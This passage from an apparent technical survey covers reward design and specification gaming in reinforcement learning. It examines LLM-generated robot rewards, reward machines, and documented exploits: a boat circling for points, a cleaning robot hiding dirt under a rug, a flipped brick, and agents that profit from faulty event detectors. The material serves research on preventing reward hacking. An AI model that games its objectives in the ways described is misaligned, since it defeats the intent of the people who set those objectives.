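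Lee and colleagues' system, Reward Design Agent (RDA), adds video to the search. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a component for each. After the robot trains on this reward, GPT-5 examines images of its behaviour and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average visual score and uses a written diagnosis of the failures to guide the next revision.

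RDA's early rewards led to unwanted behaviour as well. The humanoid leaned its torso against the package to push it to the target. It succeeded every time, but its alignment rating, which measures how well the behaviour follows the instruction, was only 0.30 out of 1. One subtask was to place both hands on the back of the package. But the reward was a weighted sum, and the humanoid gained more from moving the package than it lost through poor hand contact.

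The revised code multiplies the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If contact is 0.9 for the left hand and 0.1 for the right, the robot now receives a tenth of the reward for forward motion. Over several rounds, alignment rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

Named events in a fixed order could have prevented both failures, as in this machine:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
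|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (hands not in place) | both hands on the package, away from target | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₀ | package at target | failed | 0 |
| u₁ (both hands on) | a hand comes off | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₁ | package at target, both hands still on it | done | 1 |

A robot that throws the package gains 0.2 when it takes hold and loses 0.2 when it lets go. The machine is back in u₀ when the package lands, so the throw earns nothing. A robot that pushes the package with its torso, without using both hands, never reaches u₁, so the machine goes to "failed" with no reward when the package arrives. The automaton is better than a weighted sum here because forward motion cannot compensate for a missing stage. RDA's multiplication achieves much the same in ordinary code.

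Both solutions depend on someone naming hand contact as a requirement. The machine's contact event is either true or false, so the machine would also accept a robot that rests its palms lightly on the box and pushes with its torso. RDA's code would give that robot less reward, provided the code's contact values reflect how firmly the hands press.

GPT-4.1 produced the alignment ratings by scoring five videos of each policy four times. This measure favours RDA, which selects rewards by visual judgement, over Eureka, which receives no images. The gap was also much smaller on short tabletop tasks, where Eureka's rating was 0.87 and RDA's was 0.95. On the four humanoid tasks, Eureka's rating was 0.47 and RDA's was 0.70, but Eureka's success rate was slightly higher than RDA's.

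A larger search helped when the selection score covered the behaviour that mattered. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of rewards per round from one to eight on two tasks, RDA's alignment rose from 0.46 to 0.84.

RDA still performed poorly when the reward for one stage interfered with the next. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it at the basket. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy explicit information about the current subtask, which an agent trained with a reward machine already has.

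### Strained motors and ambiguous instructions

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) adapted Eureka for real robots in *DrEureka*. They note that a simulated robot can often raise its score by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. The search then favours rewards without safety terms, such as a penalty on motor torque, because those terms lower the score. To counter this, Ma, Liang and colleagues ask the language model for stability, smoothness and other desirable behaviour in the original prompt.

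DrEureka uses domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction and mass during simulated training so that the policy can cope with the real world. DrEureka tested the resulting policies on a four-legged robot that had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Domain randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | none | 0 | 0 |
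| DrEureka, with safety instruction | none | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | chosen by the language model | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| written by experts | chosen by experts | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows both lack randomization, so the difference between them comes from the reward. This suggests that the safety instruction mattered a great deal, although luck in the search may also have contributed, since all DrEureka policies used the same selected reward. Lee and colleagues cite DrEureka as showing that safety prompts make rewards harder to hack. But the track test measured speed and distance, which don't show whether a robot that fails to walk learned to exploit the simulator or can't cope with real physics.

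A reward automaton could treat excessive torque as an event that incurs a penalty or ends the episode. Tracking the order of events would not help, because the torque limit applies throughout the task. The designer would still have to choose the size of the penalty, and Ma and colleagues warn in the DrEureka paper that a safety term that dominates the other reward terms can make the robot overly cautious.

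Some unwanted behaviour comes from an ambiguous instruction. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) describes a system that writes dense reward code and revises it after a person watches videos of the trained robot. When the system was asked to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down, the robot lay the wrong way up. The user commented on the orientation of its torso, and the next reward corrected it. In an automaton, a single event for the right orientation would have been enough to prevent this, but nobody had specified the orientation before seeing the video.

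Xie and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which a robot opens a cabinet by pulling the edge of the door, which could damage the robot and the cabinet. Specifying the order of events would help here, since an automaton could require "handle grasped" before "door open". The user's comment, "use the door handles", gives a language model enough information to write that requirement as an automaton or as free-form code. The researchers gave the feedback in the experiments themselves, but they worked from videos and learning curves without looking at the code.

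### When to trust a comparison between rewards

A search also requires choosing how long to train before comparing candidates. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RHYVE* by copying a partly trained agent several times. They trained each copy briefly on a different reward, then scored all the copies on the same task. Starting from the same agent removes differences in earlier experience.

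Reward rankings were unreliable when the original agent was weak. In the cabinet-opening task, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a dense reward that helped the agent get started, but later ones consistently favoured a reward closer to the actual task. Wu and colleagues recommend acting on a comparison only if the winner has a clear margin and repeated comparisons agree.

Agents then trained briefly on the dense reward before switching to the later one. With these hand-structured rewards, their final success score averaged 0.163, compared with 0.022 for agents trained on the later reward throughout. With two sets of rewards generated by language models, the same schedule raised the average peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in the other. For the second set, training without a switch was selected in a test on separate random seeds. The evidence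 that switching helps is therefore weaker for generated rewards, and no single schedule worked best.

A short trial is likely to favour dense code over a sparse automaton, because a weak agent seldom triggers the automaton's later events. The trial would then show which format helps early learning rather than which one resists gaming. Even a reliable ranking doesn't protect against a faulty task score. If the score counts only deliveries, a reward for throwing can win every comparison by a clear margin.

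The peak scores in these experiments were much higher than the final ones. With the hand-structured rewards, the switching schedule reached an average peak of 0.389 before falling to 0.163. Ma and colleagues took the highest of ten scores from each of Eureka's final training runs, so their results may also overstate how well the robots performed at the end of training.

### What dense code can express

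In continuous control, where an agent sets quantities such as joint torques at every step, the quality of a movement often matters as much as its result. Gait, smoothness and effort vary by degree, and a few true-or-false events describe them poorly. Consider four torque patterns for one motor, in newton metres, over four steps:

| Torque | Effort (sum of squares) | Jerkiness (sum of squared changes) | Times above 20 |
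|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 19, 19, 19, 19 | 1,444 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 19, 0, 19 | 722 | 1,083 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 21, 10 | 741 | 242 | 1 |

Dense code can subtract small multiples of effort and jerkiness, which favours the first pattern. A simple reward machine with the event "torque above 20" penalizes only the brief spike in the fourth pattern and treats the other three alike. Adding thresholds would bring it closer to the dense penalty, but three thresholds for each of the 12 joints on DrEureka's walking robot would require 36 events.

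The package task has a similar difficulty with the word "gently". RDA's revised code gives the most reward for pushing at a speed close to 0.4, and less as the speed moves away from that value. An event could mark speeds that are too high, but it would not guide the robot within the permitted range.

Restricting the reward format can also make learning harder. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with L2R, an earlier system in which a language model builds rewards from a fixed set of components. Where possible, they gave L2R components from the experts' rewards. L2R matched Eureka on simple balancing tasks but scored far lower on robots with many joints, even when both systems had generated the same number of rewards. However, L2R doesn't use automata, and the comparison measured task scores rather than gaming.

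Sparse rewards did even worse in Lee and colleagues' tabletop experiments. Agents rewarded only for success completed 17% of episodes, compared with 74% for agents given the experts' dense rewards. A reward machine that gives a reward only at the end would have the same problem.

A designer can combine the two formats, because the original definition of a reward machine allows a separate reward function on each transition. The machine could require the robot to grasp the package before pushing it, while dense code within each stage penalizes effort and rewards a suitable speed. An agent could still game that code.

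One of Eureka's own programs contains a fault of this kind. Ma and colleagues print it as an example of how the search improves a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. The program is meant to penalize fast spinning. For a spin speed ω above 0.5, it subtracts

0.2 × e^(−5(ω − 0.5)).

The minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty shrink as the object spins faster:

| Spin speed | Penalty |
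|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 |
| 2.0 | 0.0001 |

The agent therefore loses more reward when an object spins slightly too fast than when it spins much too fast. A simple reward machine with a fixed penalty for the event "spinning too fast" could not have this error, because the size of its penalty does not depend on the speed. A short test comparing the Python version's penalty at two speeds would have revealed the error before any robot trained on it.

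## A boat race and a cleaning task: repeated points and side effects

A robot's gait varies by degree, but points in a game usually come from separate events, such as hitting a target, that an automaton can represent directly. One of the best-known cases of reward gaming comes from such a game.

### Circling in a lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward because its researchers assumed a high score would mean a well-run race.

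The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It steered in a wide circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally cannot earn as much.

DeepMind (2020) treats the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. Dharna and colleagues say the map also contributed. Without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever.

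Writing the reward as an automaton doesn't by itself remove the loophole. The game's own scoring is a reward machine with one state, which gives points for the event "target hit" and stays in that state. To remove the loophole, the designer has to choose different events or reward them differently.

### Ordered checkpoints

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small version of the race in which the rewards are easy to calculate. The track is a ring of eight squares, and every second square has an arrow that points clockwise. The boat earns 3 for entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction and loses 1 at every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures clockwise movement minus counter-clockwise movement.

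A lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 in eight steps. Moving forward onto an arrow and back off it earns 3 − 2 = 1 in two steps, the same rate, so the written reward gives the agent no reason to prefer laps. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on this reward alone finds the back-and-forth exploit. That may be because the exploit involves two squares and a lap involves eight.

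A reward machine with ordered checkpoints gives the same 3 points, but only for the next arrow in the sequence:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | enters arrow 1 | u₁ | 3 |
| u₁ | enters arrow 2 | u₂ | 3 |
| u₂ | enters arrow 3 | u₃ | 3 |
| u₃ | enters arrow 4 | u₀ | 3 |

All other events leave the machine in its current state and earn nothing, and every step still subtracts 1 from the reward. A boat that moves back and forth over arrow 1 earns 3 the first time. The machine is then in u₁, where entering arrow 1 again has no effect.

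Ordinary code can do this with one flag per arrow:

```python
def reward(arrow, memory):              # arrow: the one just entered, or None
    r = -1                              # every step costs 1
    if arrow and arrow not in memory["paid"]:
        r += 3
        memory["paid"].add(arrow)
        if len(memory["paid"]) == 4:    # all four: start a new lap
            memory["paid"].clear()
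    return r
```

| Behaviour over 100 steps | Original reward | Ordered machine | Code with flags | Net laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sail clockwise | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| shuffle on one arrow | 50 | −97 | −97 | 0 |

The flags don't track the order of the arrows, so the protection against shuffling comes from giving each reward only once per lap. Code can also prevent shuffling without memory by subtracting 3 whenever the boat backs off an arrow, which makes each shuffle a net loss of 2.

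The ordered machine doesn't measure laps exactly. After arrow 4, a boat could reverse almost all the way round and enter arrow 1 again from the correct side. The automaton would still give it all four rewards for no net progress, but the round trip takes 14 steps, so the step penalty brings the total to 12 − 14 = −2.

In CoastRunners, a designer would have to spread the checkpoints along the whole course. If the designer used the three lagoon targets as a repeating sequence, the boat would hit them in order on every circle and the machine would give a reward each time. Choosing good checkpoints requires recognizing that the reward should depend on progress around the course, and OpenAI's researchers had not realized that the score failed to measure this progress. As remedies, they suggested learning from human demonstrations, human feedback and experience with similar games.

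Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. A reward given once for each new level would remove the incentive to stay, whether it was written as an automaton or as free-form code.

### Dirt under a rug

Giving a reward only once doesn't help if the agent didn't deserve it the first time. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a cleaning robot on a 5×5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. The robot can move, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. Vacuuming picks up one unit of dirt or, if the robot is at the bin, drops the unit it is carrying. The robot can carry only one unit at a time.

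The written reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that are empty or covered. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24, since the bin is never included. The true objective is the number of units delivered to the bin. During training, the agent's reward is the change in the sensor count, so it receives 1 for covering dirt and 1 for picking it up, but nothing for delivering it. Potential-based shaping guides the agent towards the dirt and the bin.

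Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, one that covered all the dirt and one that carried it to the bin. Their average sensor counts were almost the same, 24.0 and 23.9, but the covering policy delivered nothing and the carrying policy delivered 3.6 units. A DQN agent then trained for 500 episodes of 40 steps on one fixed layout. In its final test, the agent covered two dirty squares and delivered nothing.

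To correct this, Osei added a penalty of 1 for each covered square and another 1 if the robot was still carrying dirt at the end. The training reward subtracted twice this penalty, so covering a square now lowered the reward by 1 overall. The table is based on Osei's totals for one final test of each agent.

| Outcome | Sensor reward only | With the added cost |
|---|---|---|
| units covered | 2 | 0 |
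| units delivered | 0 | 2 |
| units still carried at the end | 0 | 1 |
| increase in sensor count | 2 | 3 |

Osei also gives a final count of 23 for both agents, but an increase of 2 from 20 would make the first agent's count 22. The paper states that the second agent abandoned no dirt, but that agent had a cost of 1 and covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode carrying a unit of dirt.

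The discount factor may explain why. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that comes 14 steps after a pickup is worth only 0.98 at the time of the pickup, less than the reward of 1. Ignoring shaping, an agent that picks up dirt early can therefore gain from carrying it until time runs out. The agent also can't tell when the episode is about to end, because its input doesn't include the time.

The two agents also differed in more than the penalty. The second trained for 800 episodes, and Osei describes giving it demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations and deliveries fell back towards the level of the agent without the penalty, so the penalty alone was apparently not enough to sustain honest cleaning.

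### The cleaning task as a reward machine

Whether a reward machine still allows the exploit depends on its events. The table shows the total reward, without discounting or step costs, for three possible machines.

| Machine | Covers all four | Picks up one and keeps it | Delivers all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives 1 when a square stops reading as dirty | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| the same, but covering ends the episode with no reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
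| gives 1 when dirt reaches the bin | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first machine allows both exploits. The second prevents covering because the designer named it, but still rewards a pickup without a delivery. The third prevents both because it rewards the true objective directly. One line of code that returns 1 for each delivery would work just as well.

Osei deliberately ruled out that solution. The agent never receives the number of deliveries during training, because the experiment represents cases where the designer can't measure the true objective. A reward machine with the event "dirt reaches the bin" would need to detect deliveries, which the experiment assumes the designer can't do.

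### Episodes with the same event trace

Even the third machine would give all four points to a robot that knocked over a vase on the way to the bin. A simple reward machine's reward and next state depend only on its current state and the events at that step. Every episode starts in the same machine state, u₀, so two episodes with identical event traces pass through the same states and receive the same rewards, whatever else happened in them.

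Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel and take it to a door, and the only events are "parcel" and "door".

| Step | First episode | Second episode | Events in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | picks up the parcel | picks up the parcel | parcel |
| 2 | crosses an empty square | knocks over a vase | none |
| 3 | crosses an empty square | crosses an empty square | none |
| 4 | reaches the door | reaches the door | door |

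No choice of states, transitions or rewards can make the second episode score lower. Checking the automaton can't reveal the broken vase either, because the automaton's input doesn't include the vase.

A reward that ignores damage ends up favouring it when damage saves time, for example when an agent carrying coffee runs and spills half. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses a gridworld with a vase on the shortest path to the goal. The reward for reaching the goal is discounted, so it favours breaking the vase over taking a longer route.

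Research on reward machines usually assumes that the sequence of events is enough to determine the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* requires the labelling function to preserve enough information for this. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an office example where the labels for coffee and office are ambiguous, and concludes that no reward machine using those labels can reproduce the actual reward.

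The argument doesn't apply to the original, more general kind of reward machine, which can penalize the broken vase even if no event is defined for it, though the penalty is then ordinary code inside the automaton.

Free-form code has a similar limit, because two episodes that agree on every variable the code reads get the same reward. Code can read more variables than a short event list contains, but its author still has to decide which ones matter and how. Osei's sensor formula could distinguish an empty square from a covered one, but it counts both as clean. Omissions are easier to find in an event list, because a reader can go through a dozen names and ask what is missing. With code, the reader first has to work out which variables affect the reward.

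### Naming the damage in advance

The most direct way to address side effects is to add a forbidden event, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did for the decorations in their office environment. The designer must know what kind of damage could occur and how to detect it. Leike and colleagues consider listing every such constraint laborious and brittle, and doubt that it would scale.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) tested rewards that software builds from temporal logic. The method treats safety rules separately from goals. Once the agent breaks a safety rule, it gets a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode, and no other part of the specification can offset this.

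The comparison used existing safety gridworlds, including a conveyor-belt task for which "vase broken" was named as an event. Average task completion on the conveyor belt was 61% with the original reward, 27% with true-or-false events and 29% with graded ones. In another task, where the agent has to push a box out of its way without leaving it where it can't be moved back, the three rewards scored between 50% and 53%. These figures average over the whole of training, so the low scores on the conveyor belt could reflect slow learning rather than more broken vases, but naming the event was not enough to produce good results.

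Another option is to use separate constraints, which limit the total harm however much reward the agent could gain by causing more. With only a penalty, the agent will cause harm whenever the reward it gains exceeds the penalty. To set a constraint, the designer needs to know how to measure the harm and how much of it to allow.

Osei shows what such a limit could guarantee. Each unit of dirt that raises the sensor count is delivered, covered or still in the robot's possession at the end, so

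increase in sensor count = units delivered + cost.

If training limits the cost to K, the robot must deliver at least the increase in the sensor count minus K. Osei proved this but didn't train an agent under a hard limit. An idle robot also satisfies the guarantee, with zero on both sides. More importantly, the equation holds because the environment allows exactly two ways to fool the sensor and the cost covers both. If the robot could also switch the sensor off, the count could rise without any delivery or cost.

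### Penalizing side effects in general

Other methods are meant to discourage damage that nobody has listed. One subtracts a penalty from the reward based on how much the current state differs from a baseline, such as the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The designer doesn't have to mention the vase but must choose the baseline, a measure of difference and the size of the penalty.

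Leike and colleagues warn that using inaction as the baseline may lead an agent to avoid its task, or to finish it and then undo the result. If doing nothing would have left a room dirty, for example, a cleaning robot could reduce its penalty by putting the dirt back.

Two further methods measure what the agent could still do after it acts. The future-tasks method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete other tasks it might receive later, which requires a probability distribution over those tasks. Attainable utility preservation penalizes actions that change the agent's ability to earn other rewards. In some simple problems, choosing those other rewards at random was enough to prevent side effects, so the designer needed to know very little about the possible damage. But *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) acknowledges that the penalty can lower performance on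 the main task, which may tempt developers to weaken it. The paper also advises against relying blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

An agent can preserve its own abilities while harming someone else. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore add other agents' interests to the reward. Three of the paper's four authors, Klassen, Toro Icarte and McIlraith, also helped develop reward machines. In the basic version, the agent receives an extra reward when it finishes:

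extra reward = γ × α × (expected future return of the others).

The coefficient α sets how much weight the other agents get. A related version for agents that act at the same time adds a share of the rewards the others receive at each step.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the second version in a gridworld where two agents each have to build a box. Both need the only key to the factory. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second can't finish and loses 100 points.

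| Weight α | First agent's behaviour | First agent's return | Second agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| between 0.011 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it becomes worthwhile once α exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011, without the designer having to write a rule about returning keys. Letting the other agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so the threshold for that is 1.

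The designer did have to supply the second agent's rewards, however, and that agent's behaviour was fixed in advance. The method requires a probability distribution over what other agents value, and Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain a realistic one. It also requires weights on those agents' interests. In another of their examples, one agent has a garden on the shortest path to the exit. With a weight of 1 on that agent's interests, the acting agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it builds a fence, for a penalty of 50, and forces a third agent to take the longer route too.

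The extra reward can also discourage an agent from finishing, because the agent can avoid a negative final reward by never stopping. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting, and the agent can always reach an ending.

In a 2023 paper that *Expectation Alignment* (2024) cites, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith later extended the idea to "epistemic side effects", which are changes to what others know or believe. For instance, if a robot moves a tool while its owner is away, the owner will look for it in the wrong place.

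A simple reward machine can't calculate these general penalties from a short list of events, because they depend on the full state of the environment. But a designer can calculate them in separate code and add them to the machine's output, so that the machine only has to specify the task.

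## Wrong event detection in a mining task and in brick stacking

A simple reward machine ignores damage that none of its events describe. It can also fail when every event has the right name, because the labelling function may detect an event that didn't happen or miss one that did. If the reward depends on the true events and only the agent's own information is faulty, the agent loses reward when it acts on an error. But if the reward depends on the faulty labels, the agent can get more reward by causing errors.

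### Gold that may be pyrite

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen et al., 2022) studies a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Its reward machine has two non-terminal states, u₀ for "no gold yet" and u₁ for "has gold", and gives a reward of 1 if the robot reaches the depot in u₁. Arriving without gold ends the episode with no reward. The robot knows its position but never learns whether a dig produced gold. It has only an estimated probability of gold for each square.

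*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) revisits the task with a layout in which four squares at the right edge contain gold and two squares closer to the depot contain worthless iron pyrite. The robot's estimate for one of the pyrite squares is 0.6.

The robot needs the machine's state to decide whether to keep digging or go to the depot. The simplest method, thresholding, treats an event as true if its probability is at least 0.5. A robot that digs at the 0.6 square therefore concludes that the machine is in u₁, although the true state is still u₀. Each new estimate builds on the last, so the mistake persists until the robot arrives at the depot with pyrite.

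A second method, independent belief updating, keeps a probability for every machine state. If the robot thinks it has gold with probability b and digs at a square with estimate p, the new probability is b + (1 − b)p. This treats every dig as fresh evidence. But a square either contains gold or doesn't, so digging there again reveals nothing. For a square with an estimate of 0.3, the error grows quickly:

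| Digs at the same square | Independent updating | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

To fix this, Li and colleagues estimate the machine's state directly from everything the agent has observed and done. In the 2022 paper, a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step, learns to predict the state while the policy trains. The 2024 paper generalizes this as temporal dependency modelling. The small mining grid needs no network, because it is enough to update the estimate only the first time the robot digs at each square. For the other tasks, the researchers trained networks on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, labelled with the true events and machine states.

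### What the robots did

Two more tasks hide information from the agent. In Traffic Light, a vehicle has to drive through a junction, collect a package and return home. Its camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't check from outside the kitchen.

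| Task | Thresholding | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | takes pyrite to the depot | digs repeatedly at the same squares | digs at several squares, then delivers |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | stays outside | does the chores |

The robot outside the kitchen makes the same mistake as the one that keeps digging. It treats every step as a new one-in-three chance that each chore is done. After ten steps, it puts the probability that all three are done at about 95%, when the correct figure is 1 in 27, or about 4%.

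Li and colleagues found that, over eight training runs per task, an agent using temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast and as well as one with access to the true labels. An agent with memory but no estimate of the machine's state made little progress. All three methods worked in a fourth task, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour. The detectors were least certain near the distance at which a touch began to count, and the car learned to drive closer.

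The remedy requires someone to supply true machine states for the training data, and Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn from. A general-purpose detector avoids some of this work. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the colour of the vehicle's square in Traffic Light, the state estimates based on its answers were nearly as accurate as those based on a detector trained for the task. However, they tested GPT-4o only with thresholding and independent updating.

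### Mistakes that cost the agent reward

In both papers, the reward during training comes from the true labels, so the robot that delivers pyrite gets no reward for it. The 2024 paper also proves that the choice of detector does not affect which behaviour is best, because the detector supplies information to the agent and is not used to compute the reward.

The vehicle that reverses through the junction also loses reward. It earns 1 for the package and 1 for returning home, but the second reward becomes −1 if it has crossed on red. In the 2022 version, the light is red about 36% of the time, so one blind crossing lowers the expected reward for returning home from 1 to 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

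According to Li and colleagues, the agents reverse because thresholding cannot represent uncertainty. The estimated machine state is "no violation" after every blind crossing, whatever the light was, which probably makes it hard for the learning algorithm to connect the later penalty with the crossing. The 2022 paper describes such agents as exploiting errors in their own model, but they do not fit the definition of gaming, because their reward is low. Better training or a better estimate of the machine's state would improve their reward and behaviour.

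### Mistakes that earn the agent reward

Now suppose the detector's output determines the reward. The robot can dig up and deliver real gold in 20 steps, or a look-alike in 5. The detector always accepts real gold and accepts the look-alike 80% of the time. A delivery that the machine accepts earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

| Choice | Value with true labels | Value with the detector's labels |
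|---|---|---|
| real gold, 20 steps | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| look-alike, 5 steps | 0 | 0.8 × 0.774 = 0.619 |

Training steers the robot towards the gold if the labels are true, but towards the look-alike if they come from the detector. A better learning algorithm reaches the look-alike sooner. The automaton is correct in both cases. Ordinary code that gives 1 for a delivery after the same detector has reported gold would have the same exploit.

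To make real gold the better choice, the detector would have to accept the look-alike less than 46% of the time. That assumes the robot has only one attempt. If it can see that the machine is still in u₀ and dig again, at a cost of one step, and if each detection is independent, an acceptance rate of p makes the look-alike worth

0.774p / (1 − 0.95(1 − p)).

This is 0.764 for p = 0.8 and 0.534 for p = 0.1. The look-alike remains the better choice until p falls below about 4%. A small random error rate therefore gives little protection when the agent can try again with little loss. If the detector always classifies a given rock the same way, retrying on that rock doesn't help, but the robot can learn which rocks pass.

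The junction example changes in the same way. A detector that reports "red light crossed" only when the light was more likely than not red would never report it for a blind crossing. The vehicle would get the full reward every time, so reversing would be the best policy because it is faster.

### Learning the automaton from noisy labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents Prob-IRM, a system that learns an automaton from noisy event traces when the designer doesn't have one. It samples several possible event traces from each noisy one, and a logic-based learning program searches for a small automaton that fits most of the samples. An earlier version, described in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), stored the agent's action values in a table. The newer version trains a neural network with PPO and also works in continuous environments.

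Even a good sensor is often wrong when it reports a rare event. In the paper's office example, coffee is on 2 of 108 squares, and the sensor is correct 99% of the time both on squares with coffee and on squares without it. When it reports coffee, there is only a 65% chance that the agent has found some, because false alarms from the many empty squares are about half as common as correct detections.

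Prob-IRM calculates its training reward from these uncertain labels. For tasks that give 1 for success and −1 for permanent failure, the reward at each step is

(increase in the probability of success) − (increase in the probability of failure),

where both probabilities are the system's current estimates for the machine's end states. Without discounting, an agent that raises the estimated probability of success from 0 to 0.6 earns 0.6, whether or not it has delivered any coffee.

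False detections can raise that estimate by themselves. When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with a correct, hand-written automaton did worse than agents with a learned one. The paper explains that at every step there was some probability of wrongly moving to the success state, and these probabilities accumulated. The system stops once the estimated probability of having reached an end state is at least 0.5, so the accumulation could end the episode early. It was slower with the learned automaton.

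Even so, idling may not have been the best policy. Suppose false detections move 0.2% of the remaining probability to the success state at each step. An idle agent would pass the 0.5 limit after 347 steps. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, its reward would be only about 0.16, compared with about 0.74 for a real delivery after 30 steps. Gaming would become attractive if the agent could find a place where false detections were much more frequent.

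Prob-IRM has a partial safeguard because it assumes that the environment reports the true outcome, for example through a human supervisor. It compares this outcome with its estimate after every episode. If the estimated probability of success is 0.6 and the task is unfinished, the error is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. The system learns a new automaton when the average error exceeds 0.6, subject to a minimum number of episodes. Relearning can correct a wrong automaton but does not change the sensors. Since the true outcome is available, a designer could also base the final reward on it and use the estimates only for shaping.

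When only the first sensor was noisy, agents using Prob-IRM learned the coffee task about as well as agents with a hand-written automaton, even when a report was correct only 80% of the time. At the same noise level, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, slightly worse on four and far worse on five. If each report has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 51% for three reports and 33% for five.

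### Labels corrupted after training

Agents can also encounter faulty labels for the first time after training. In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained agents on perfect labels and rewards until the agents succeeded in every test episode. The researchers then removed or replaced randomly chosen events in the labelling function's output. The agents had stopped learning by then, so they couldn't adapt to the errors or exploit them.

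| Share of outputs altered | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% | 99% |
| 30% | 61% | 97% |
| 50% | 45% | 93% |

In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button and then searches two rooms for the cookie that appears. In SymbolWorld, a sign at the start shows which symbol to collect and sometimes in which room. All of the failures in SymbolWorld came from agents that went to the wrong symbol. If the sign is mislabelled, the automaton moves to the branch for a different task, and the agent pursues the wrong goal even if every later label is correct. SymbolWorld looks robust because random noise seldom occurs at that moment, but an attacker could choose the moment, and so could an agent in training if the error increased its reward.

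*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) studies deliberate interference of this kind. The thesis proposes "blinding attacks" meant to degrade the performance of trained agents and tests them in three environments.

### The flipped brick

An agent can exploit an event detector even without sensor noise if the detector's test doesn't match the event it is named for. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one brick on another. One version of the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside. The robot turned the brick over, which raised the underside without lifting the brick off the table.

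This worked because of the geometry. Suppose both bricks are 4 cm high and 12 cm long. The table lists the heights of two points on the brick the robot should move.

| Position of the brick | Middle of the underside | Centre of the brick |
|---|---|---|
| upright on the table | 0 cm | 2 cm |
| upside down on the table | 4 cm | 2 cm |
| standing on end | 6 cm | 6 cm |
| stacked on the other brick | 4 cm | 6 cm |

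Flipping a brick upside down raises its underside to the same height as stacking it does. A reward machine that defines the event "brick lifted" as "underside above 3 cm" would therefore reward the flip.

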